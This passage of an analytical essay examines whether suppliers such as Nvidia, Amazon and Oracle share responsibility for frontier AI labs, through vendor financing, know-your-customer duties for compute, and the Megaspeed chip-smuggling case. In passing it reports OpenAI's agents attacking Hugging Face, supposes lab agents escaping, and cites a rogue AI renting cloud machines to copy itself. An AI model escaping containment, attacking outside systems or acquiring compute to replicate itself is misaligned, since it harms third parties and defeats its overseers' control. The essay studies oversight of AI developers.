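OpenAI's disclosure doesn't by itself require its suppliers to stop selling to it, because a lab can fix a fault, and OpenAI paused its training in response. Suppliers would have a much stronger reason to stop if OpenAI refused to answer questions about the fault or if the fault kept recurring.

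Nvidia would probably get a report like the one in the last row early, because its engineers work closely with the labs. Nothing public suggests that a manager has told those engineers to keep such worries out of their emails. If a manager ever does, Nvidia will be in much the same position as the company with the deep fryer.

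## Investment, vendor financing and the supplier as co-venturer

Nvidia hears the labs' warnings as both a shareholder and a supplier. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Took a $30 Billion Investment From Nvidia* (2026), and has also invested in Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also own parts of labs that rent their machines. Arms dealers and power companies don't usually own a share of what their customers are planning, but business partners do, and they are usually responsible for what they do together.

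### From seller to partner

Suppose an oven maker sells a bakery one oven for cash. It then has no further stake in the bakery. If it signs a ten-year contract to supply ovens, it needs the bakery to stay in business. If it lends the bakery the price of the ovens, or guarantees the bakery's rent, it loses money when the bakery fails. If it takes shares instead, it also gains when the bakery does well. It might go on to develop new kinds of bread with the bakers. Finally, it might buy the whole bakery, which would make it responsible if the bread makes anyone ill.

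In vendor financing, a seller uses loans, guarantees or share purchases to fund the customer who buys its goods. A supplier can use these in any order or several at once, and Nvidia has used each of them with at least one company.

### What the companies have promised and paid

News reports often mix up money that a company has paid, money it is legally bound to pay and money it has only talked about. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed its chips, but Nvidia ended up investing $30 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The guarantee it signed in August is capped at $105 billion.

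That guarantee covers part of the rent and power payments that OpenAI will owe SB Energy, the SoftBank company developing the site. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia could also take over the lease. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia pays out, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt. In exchange for the guarantee, the site will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions.

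Anthropic has deals with nearly all the major chip and cloud suppliers. In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in it and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its latest funding round included part of the Nvidia and Microsoft investments. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are now converting into non-voting shares, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power. Amazon and Google have together invested tens of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare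 deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Far more money is due to flow the other way. Anthropic has to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". These figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report on Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

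tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27% of the company, was worth about $135 billion in late 2025. OpenAI agreed at the time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Oracle has a contract, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, to supply OpenAI with computing power. Oracle has no large stake in OpenAI, but it has borrowed heavily and signed long leases to serve it, so Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI stopped paying.

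AMD's deal works in reverse, with the supplier offering its customer shares, in effect as a discount on the chips. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. If AMD shares reach $600, the highest target, the whole warrant will be worth about $96 billion.

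Nvidia also supports the neoclouds that rent out its chips. It owns 47.2 million shares in CoreWeave, worth about $4.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia turns $5B Intel stock bet into $30B windfall*. In 2025, it also agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. It has since made similar promises to other neoclouds, in some cases for a share of their revenue. These promises came to $32 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

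| Supplier and customer | Announced | Committed | Paid or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Up to $100 billion in shares | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | $30 billion in shares |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion in shares | Up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems, through Microsoft | At least part |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | – | Nvidia to buy unsold capacity | Shares worth $4.7 billion |
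| Microsoft and OpenAI | – | OpenAI to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Stake worth $135 billion in late 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion in shares | Anthropic to pay $31 billion | At least part |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Option on $5 billion more | Anthropic to pay $110 billion | $8 billion in notes by 2025 |
| Google and Anthropic | – | Anthropic to pay $111 billion | Tens of billions, together with Amazon |
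| AMD and OpenAI | 6 gigawatts of chips | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | Depends on installation and share price |
| Oracle and OpenAI | – | OpenAI to pay a reported $300 billion | Depends on delivery |

The final step is common ownership. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Kyal, *Nvidia postQ*, 2026). The purchase is expected to close in 2027 (Infobae, *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones*, 2026). Nvidia, which previously only sold chips to the people who made and ran AI models, will then be directly responsible for a site that distributes them. It will also own the target of the July attack, Hugging Face, while holding shares in the company whose agents carried it out.

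### How a supplier finances its own sales

Suppose a chipmaker invests a sum *I* in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The money comes back as revenue. If the chipmaker's gross margin is *m*, meaning the share of each sale left after the cost of making the chips, then

**gross profit recovered = *m* × *I***

and the chipmaker keeps the shares as well. It is out of pocket only for the cost of making the chips, which is (1 − *m*) × *I*.

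Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the three months to July 2026, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). If OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion investment on Nvidia products it would not otherwise have bought, Nvidia would earn $22.5 billion in gross profit at that margin. The net cost of its $30 billion of shares would then be $7.5 billion, and Nvidia would lose money only if the shares lost more than three-quarters of their value.

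This makes investing in customers look almost free, but the assumptions are optimistic. The calculation leaves out tax, overheads and the time the money takes to come back, though these matter less than the possibility that a lab won't spend the money on the investor's chips. Anthropic, for example, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. When OpenAI rents chips, part of each dollar it spends goes to the cloud firm, the landlord and the power company.

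The most doubtful assumption is that Nvidia wouldn't otherwise have sold the chips. While chips are scarce, another customer would have bought them, and Nvidia would have earned the same gross profit without investing anything. A better formula is

**gross profit recovered = *m* × *s* × *a* × *I***

where *s* is the share of the investment that the lab spends on the investor's chips, and *a* is the share of those sales that wouldn't have happened anyway.

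| Spent on the investor's chips (*s*) | Extra sales (*a*) | Gross profit recovered | Net cost of $30 billion in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 50% | 100% | $11.25 billion | $18.75 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $4.5 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Any share | 0% | $0 | $30 billion |

Nvidia said in August that it was short of supply, so for now the last row may be closest to the truth. The deals may still be good investments. Nvidia gained $23.7 billion on its shareholdings in the first half of its financial year, mostly on paper. The deals also help it win later sales, when chips may no longer be scarce. Daniel Newman, an analyst quoted by Asianet Newsable, thinks the neoclouds matter to Nvidia because, unlike Google and Amazon, they won't design rival chips.

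Under the guarantee, by contrast, Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. Huang said the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion in revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). At a 75% margin, that is $150 billion in gross profit, so Nvidia could pay the full $105 billion and still have $45 billion left. But if OpenAI defaulted, it would probably have stopped buying chips too, so Nvidia would have to pay just as it lost the expected revenue. An analyst quoted in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) similarly calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown because it sells to AI companies and also owns shares in them.

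Critics call these deals circular financing because money leaves the supplier as an investment and returns as sales. Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular. He has a point about the guarantee, because the supplier pays nothing under it as long as OpenAI pays its rent, but the $30 billion investment fits the description much better. Investors dislike circular deals because they can make demand look stronger than it is. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent billions to young phone companies to buy its products, and lost much of the money when they failed.

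Investors have more reason than other people to care whether vendor financing makes Nvidia's sales look stronger than they are. For everyone else, it matters more whether the financing lets a lab build something it couldn't otherwise have built.

### Are they joint ventures?

American law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons "to carry on as co-owners a business for profit". A joint venture is roughly a partnership for a single project. When deciding whether a joint venture exists, courts generally look for a common purpose, shared profits and losses, and some say for each party in running the project. Partners are liable for the business's debts, so companies often state in their contracts that they are not partners.

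Courts are reluctant to treat people who only provide money as partners. In 1927 New York's highest court considered some lenders who had rescued a firm of stockbrokers in return for 40% of its profits, within limits. They could inspect the books and veto risky business, but the court held that they were only protecting their loan. Too much control can change the answer. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Minnesota made Cargill, a grain company, pay what a local grain dealer owed to farmers, because Cargill had financed the dealer and interfered so much in its business that the dealer was acting on Cargill's behalf. (That was a ruling about agents, not partners.)

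A chip or cloud company would probably win if someone sued it as a lab's partner. The signs of partnership that courts look for are still useful for judging responsibility, because they show who has taken on a project as their own. A supplier that helps to plan a lab's risky project, funds part of it and expects a share of the profits can't say afterwards that it only sold chips or computing time.

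The Ohio project shows most of these marks. Nvidia and OpenAI both want the site built and filled with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has $1.5 billion invested in SB Energy, so it gains if the project succeeds. Because of the guarantee, it also bears some of the loss if the project fails. But it has little say in what OpenAI does there. The rights it has disclosed mainly concern the lease after a default, and none of them lets it inspect a training run.

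Amazon and Google have even less formal control over Anthropic. Their shares carry no votes while the two companies hold them, and Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Reuters reports that the two companies also handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and compete with it. They are unusual partners because each might want its own model to take customers from Claude.

The fullest official account of such deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. The agency had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information on their partnerships. Staff found that the cloud firms had received shares in the labs, rights to some of their revenue, and various rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs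 also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, so *s* was high in those deals.

The FTC staff worried mainly about competition. They thought the deals could make it harder for labs to change clouds and for rival developers to get computing power, and could give the cloud firms sensitive information about the labs. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they wrote before the largest deals. But they found shared revenue and rights of control, which are two features of a joint venture, so it is hard to describe the cloud firms as passive shareholders.

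Oracle and AMD look much less like partners. Oracle depends on OpenAI mainly as a landlord depends on its largest tenant. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares, but AMD has no claim on OpenAI's profits and earns only what OpenAI pays for chips. If this test is any guide, AMD is closer to an ordinary seller than Nvidia is, even though the warrant is very unusual.

### What a stake adds to responsibility

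A supplier that invests may contribute more to what the lab builds. Nvidia says in its quarterly report that AI clouds and model makers currently lack the credit to secure the infrastructure they need, and that it offers guarantees to help. By Nvidia's account, the guarantees therefore allow some projects to be built sooner or on a larger scale. Nvidia's name also helps the start-ups it invests in. Umesh Padval, a venture capitalist, told TechCrunch that everyone felt safe when Nvidia was among a start-up's shareholders, according to Infobae.

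The size of this contribution depends on whether the lab could have found the money elsewhere. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in hand, so a $10 billion investment probably made little difference to what it could train. OpenAI would have struggled more to replace a $105 billion guarantee. The size of a stake is therefore a poor measure of a supplier's contribution, because even a fairly small stake can decide whether a project happens when the lab has no other way to fund it.

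Profit is a poor measure of how much a supplier did to cause a harm. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and gains that large from a risky business can make Amazon seem responsible for the risk. But a retired teacher whose pension fund buys Anthropic shares on the stock market will also gain if Anthropic does well, and hardly anyone would blame her for an accident.

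The division of losses is more troubling. Fortune estimated Amazon's stake at between $135 billion and $160 billion. If Anthropic caused a $10 trillion catastrophe, Amazon would lose at most the value of its shares, less than 2% of the damage, unless a court found that Amazon itself had done something wrong. Strangers would bear most of the rest. An investor in this position shares fully in a gamble's gains but bears little of its worst losses, whereas a traditional partner can lose personal assets such as a house. The investor therefore has a reason to accept more risk than those strangers would.

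An investor may also learn more than a seller does. Anyone putting $30 billion into a company will ask to see its accounts, and could also ask how it contains its models. But the information that regulators and journalists have described is mostly commercial. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud firms can see its prices and contract terms, which might affect how much compute they let it have. Those details don't help Amazon judge whether Claude is safe. A stake therefore does less to increase what a supplier knows than to increase what we can reasonably expect it to ask. If a supplier used this access to study prices but never asked about safety, it would be hard to excuse it for not knowing.

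The biggest problem is that owning a stake in a lab makes a supplier less willing to refuse it chips. Suppose a lab's agents escape again, the lab won't say why, and its chip supplier ought to suspend deliveries. While chips are scarce, a supplier that only sells chips can send them to another customer and lose almost nothing. A supplier that also owns $30 billion of the lab's shares loses $15 billion if the suspension halves their value. If it has guaranteed the lab's rent, the suspension could help cause a default that the supplier would have to cover.

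Shortages would normally make it cheap for Nvidia to cut off an irresponsible customer, but not once it has tied its money to that customer. When Huang said in October that he would cut off an irresponsible developer, Nvidia had already signed the Ohio guarantee. He may have meant what he said, but the guarantee had made it much more expensive to keep his word. American rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit for much the same reason. Nvidia isn't OpenAI's auditor, but a supplier with a duty to ask hard questions is in a similar position, and it can't use a conflict of interest it chose to create as an excuse.

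### Ordinary business, or influence for safety?

Suppliers can reply that companies often buy minority stakes in their customers. Danni Hewson, an analyst quoted by Cyprus Mail, says some circular financing was inevitable with so few companies in the field. Nvidia has backed almost 350 start-ups since the end of 2023, according to PitchBook figures cited by Infobae, and it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for what each of them does. This reply is fair for most of those stakes, but less convincing for a stake in a lab that says it might cause a catastrophe, particularly when the investor also supplies the chips, guarantees the rent and sends engineers.

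The more interesting reply is that a stake gives a supplier influence, which a responsible one could use to make the lab safer. Microsoft's history with OpenAI offers some support. The two companies set up a joint safety board to review powerful models before release, which an ordinary supplier and customer would be unlikely to do. But in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users in India without the safety board's review, and admitted this two years later. And when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, which had no seat on OpenAI's board, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Altman was back at OpenAI within five days. Microsoft clearly had influence, but in both cases it chose to get on with the business rather than slow down.

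Nvidia's shares in AI labs might give it a reason to want them to race less, but its chip sales probably give it a stronger reason to want them to race more. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, so it gains little when one lab takes customers from another, and it would lose if an accident at any of them brought down the whole industry. But labs in a race buy more chips. Nvidia earned about $87 billion in gross profit in the three months to October, and all its investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). At that rate, its gross profit over four months exceeds the value of those investments.

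A supplier can't easily defend its stake in a lab as a way to make the lab safer while also claiming that the stake gives it no influence. If it does have influence, it has to answer for how it uses it. Anthropic would surely listen to Amazon and Google, even though their shares are non-voting, because they also provide computing power and sell much of its product.

A supplier's influence is probably greatest just before it signs a deal, when the lab still needs the money. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Less than four weeks later, Nvidia announced a guarantee that OpenAI badly wanted, and the concession Nvidia got in return was the use of its chips at the site.

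## The duty to know the customer

A supplier can't judge how to use its influence over a customer until it knows who the customer is and what the customer is doing. For decades, banks have had a legal duty, called know-your-customer (KYC), to find this out. The main proposals for chip and cloud companies copy that duty.

### How banks do it

Suppose a new furniture importer asks an American bank for an account. The bank has to confirm that the company exists and find out who owns or controls it, since the names on the paperwork may belong to a lawyer or another company. It then decides how risky the account is. It asks more questions of an importer that trades with a country known for money laundering than of one that trades with Denmark. The bank keeps watching the account after it opens. If the importer starts receiving millions from a casino, the bank must report this to the government.

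The bank mostly checks whether the customer is doing what it said it would do, and doesn't have to decide whether the furniture is any good.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks obeyed them until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty. Customers also learned to split large deposits into amounts under $10,000, the level at which banks had to report them. The checks are also expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

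### The same checks for compute

Egan and Heim proposed that cloud firms run similar checks on anyone who rents enough compute to build a frontier model. They would set the threshold by the total number of calculations a project uses, starting at about the number it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A cloud firm can estimate this from its billing records:

**total calculations = chips × seconds × calculations per second × share of capacity used**

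President Biden's 2023 order on AI set 10²⁶ calculations as its threshold for reporting a training run. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a lab that runs 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed will reach the threshold in about 29 days.

Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall far below or well above the threshold, so the checks would affect few companies. An order well above the threshold usually goes through sales staff, who would know about it before the work began. For customers whose use grows gradually, the cloud firm could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

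A customer above the threshold would have to identify its directors and owners, say in general terms what the compute was for, and disclose anyone it was subletting to. The cloud firm would verify what it could and keep records, including of customers it refused. It would also watch for changes, such as signs that a customer claiming to run a finished model was training a new one. The firm would report any customer that matched a government list of warning signs, which might include unclear funding, strong ties to a hostile country, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

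A customer could evade all this by splitting a project among several clouds. Cloud firms could catch this by comparing customer lists, and cryptographic methods let two firms find the names they share without revealing the others. But rivals who share information about customers may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to say what it would allow.

They also mention in a footnote that a rogue AI model might try to rent machines to run copies of itself. A cloud firm that insisted on a verified legal identity would make this harder. This is one of the few ways an ordinary identity check helps against a loss of control.

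Heim and colleagues later described four jobs that a cloud firm could do for a regulator. As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would log how much compute each customer used. As a verifier, it would check customers' claims, such as that a model has any licence it needs. As an enforcer, it would cut off customers who broke the rules, or shut down a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

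They worry about privacy, and want cloud firms to rely on billing and hardware data instead of reading customers' code. Otherwise, foreign governments might stop trusting American clouds, and labs might move to countries with laxer rules. They acknowledge that a few companies control most large-scale compute, and that competition regulators were already examining those companies' ties to the labs. But they expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only the biggest providers and customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. This isn't very reassuring, since those customers are the ones that compete with Google and Microsoft. A cloud firm could do a rival much more harm by enforcing rules than by keeping records, and could even ruin it.

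### What American law requires

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to combat hacking. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both duties, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. Even if finished, the rule would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI.

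The closest thing to KYC for compute in American law is now *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule deals with Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips but can rent them in countries such as Malaysia. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit.

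To show that it doesn't know of any such customers, the seller has to obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data center refuses to answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of such customers, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty continues after the sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

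BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. That surprised the industry, because the bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that export controls didn't cover cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

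The new limit is very low for frontier AI. At 40% of capacity, 758 H100s would take about ten years to do 10²⁶ calculations. But the rule doesn't cover chips in American data centers, because nobody has exported them. A supplier must investigate who is renting a few hundred chips in Malaysia, while Oracle has no such duty when it rents out more than 100,000 in Texas.

### Megaspeed

Nvidia was under no such rule when it began selling to Megaspeed, but a bank would have had questions about the company. According to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, set up a unit in Singapore. Its head, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), was little known in the industry. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the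 next year. A new company with Chinese origins, a little-known head and a very large budget would match several of Egan and Heim's warning signs. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up possible diversion, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list.

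Nvidia had also sent its own inspectors, and told the government they had found the hardware where it was supposed to be. But Jensen Huang has since testified that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside every box. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that Nvidia's count had missed 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through other hardware companies, according to trade records analysed by Bloomberg. Inspectors relying on that count couldn't have noticed if any of those chips were missing. Nvidia then inspected more warehouses but wouldn't say how many chips it found there.

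In late summer 2025 Singapore's police brought Alice Huang in for questioning. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, phoned the head of BIS to ask whether the bureau was involved, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In the following weeks BIS staff had to get the bureau head's approval before contacting Nvidia. Nobody has shown that the call led to this requirement. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance, and the bureau says it follows proper procedure in enforcing the law.

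Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about servers. But NDTV Profit's *'Probe Began In 2024'* reports that they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her involvement. It adds that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people are continuing, but Megaspeed says Singapore closed its investigation without taking action against the company.

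In November 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. That month Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia processors, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records. By then Megaspeed had been on the no-sale list for five months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the listing.

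Nvidia has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said the listing prohibited "any further sales or shipments" and is still in force (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). But Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed. Both could be true if the permission covered earlier orders, or if other companies sold Megaspeed chips they already had. In either case, the listing didn't stop new chips from reaching a customer that Nvidia had decided not to serve.

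The Commerce Department finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in late November 2026. Business Standard's *Explained* says the department cited a risk of diversion, which takes less evidence to show than diversion itself.

### What the witnesses admitted

Huang gave a closed-door interview to two House committees on 1 December 2026. He began with a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part, said that by the end of the day Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. Huang publicly told the Senate the same thing two days later, but he said he didn't believe Megaspeed was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*.

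All sides therefore agree that smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China, but it remains unproven that Megaspeed was among them. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports that Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia found no evidence that it had smuggled chips.

The word "diversion" is also ambiguous. Mint describes an accusation, which Megaspeed denies, that the company rented computing capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba. If it did, the chips could have stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba used them from China. Huang's claim that Megaspeed sent no chips to China would then be true, but the American export controls would still have failed in their purpose.

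Nvidia's main defence is that it never got a formal warning. The government hadn't blacklisted Megaspeed or sent Nvidia a letter saying it needed a licence to sell to the company. Nvidia deserves some credit for listing Megaspeed anyway. But when investigators request a customer's sales records, that is a plain warning sign, and Huang had known about the investigation since 2024, so Nvidia had reason to make inquiries well before June 2025. It is hard to tell how thorough its inquiries were. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had run on Megaspeed, or why it stopped selling to the company.

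A supplier's chief executive shouldn't have a secret relationship with the head of a customer under investigation, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. The supplier's staff can't be sure that the chief executive wants them to ask hard questions.

Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Teter added Megaspeed to the list and that Huang said he learned of it only "sometime later". If so, Nvidia's lawyers acted without waiting for him, as a bank's compliance department is supposed to. But it would also mean that Huang told the public there was no diversion without knowing much about the main customer under suspicion.

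### Dummy servers and tracking software

Inspections can fail even when the inspector gets in. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the indictment, the defendants used dummy servers to fool inspectors checking that the real ones were still there. Prosecutors didn't charge Super Micro itself. Gioino reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Super Micro, Megaspeed and Nvidia.

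Other smugglers have bought chips inside the United States. *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* (Savov) describes a network that included the owner of a Houston company, who pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips abroad. A seller that checked only its foreign customers would have missed this network.

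Besides vetting buyers in Asia more strictly, Nvidia has developed software that can help to locate its chips. It announced the software in December 2025 as a tool for data centers to monitor their own machines, and customers can choose whether to install it. The software reports to a server, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

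**maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can add a delay to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer than it is.

This would catch a dummy server, which can't respond, but it is much less useful if the buyer doesn't install the software. It also wouldn't detect what Alibaba is accused of, because a rented chip in Malaysia would correctly report its location.

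### Vetting a customer everyone knows

Oracle would learn nothing useful about OpenAI from these checks, because OpenAI would pass them all. It is unclear whether OpenAI is developing its models safely, so a useful check would have to cover its safety practices.

Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that a cloud firm could ask a lab to confirm that it followed safe-development practices, if the government made the labs' voluntary promises compulsory. Congress hasn't done that, so a supplier would have to ask on its own initiative, and may object that it isn't qualified to judge the answers.

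The objection has some force, but banks have a similar problem and manage without becoming experts in their customers' businesses. The labs publish policies describing how they test their models and what they would do if a model proved dangerous. A supplier could ask whether a lab follows its own policy, which is much easier than deciding what the policy should be. This would miss a lab that follows a bad policy, so a supplier should also ask what independent experts think of the policy.

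| What the supplier wants to know | What it could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the training run? | Billing records and chip-hours | How capable the model will be |
| Can the model reach outside systems? | The cloud's own network limits | Connections through the lab's other systems |
| Can someone stop it quickly? | A drill on the actual machines | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
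| Did the lab test for dangerous abilities? | Test reports and interviews with outside testers | Whether the tests ran as described |
| Has it fixed the fault behind its last accident? | The lab's account and any outside investigation | Accidents the lab missed or kept quiet |

Not every supplier could make all these checks. A cloud firm can inspect its own network and run the drill. Nvidia would mostly have to ask its customers, though its engineers might notice wrong answers. Crusoe, which sees only the site's electricity use, could check almost nothing.

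Testing for dangerous abilities is the hardest part to verify, because a cloud firm can't see the lab's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. With this technology, a chip runs a program in a sealed part of the machine and produces a signed record of what ran. A lab could then prove that it had run a certain test on a certain model without showing anyone the model, though the proof wouldn't establish that the test was any good.

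A lab could also stage an inspection, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. It might show the supplier its most careful team, or a model prepared for the test. Unannounced visits would make this harder, and so would a signed statement from a senior executive, because a false one could expose the lab to a lawsuit. Arms exporters get a similar assurance when a buyer signs an end-user certificate, although some certificates are forged or contain false statements.

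The cost isn't a serious objection. Banks have to check millions of customers, while suppliers would have only a handful of frontier labs to check. Even if a thorough annual review cost $5 million, that would be less than 0.01% of what OpenAI is reportedly due to pay Oracle in an average year.

A better objection is that the supplier might learn too much. Anthropic would be foolish to let Google's staff study how Claude works, because Google could use that knowledge to improve Gemini. An independent reviewer could do the inspection instead and give the supplier only the conclusions it needs. For example, the reviewer could tell Google that Anthropic's containment had failed a test without revealing anything that would help Google improve its own model.

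## Refusing to sell and attaching conditions to compute

Jensen Huang accepted in October 2026 that a supplier's questions can lead it to refuse to sell, saying he would stop supplying a developer of unsafe AI. But he hedged the promise and played down the danger. The Straits Times reports that he attributed safety fears to "growing pains" at young companies.

Huang didn't say who at Nvidia would decide that a lab was unsafe, or on what evidence. SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI* points out that Nvidia has given no criteria. Huang came closest to giving one in September, when he said labs should shut down if they can't contain their experiments, as reported in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). But he was imagining a lab that admits it can't contain them. Few labs would admit that, so Nvidia would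 need evidence besides the lab's word.

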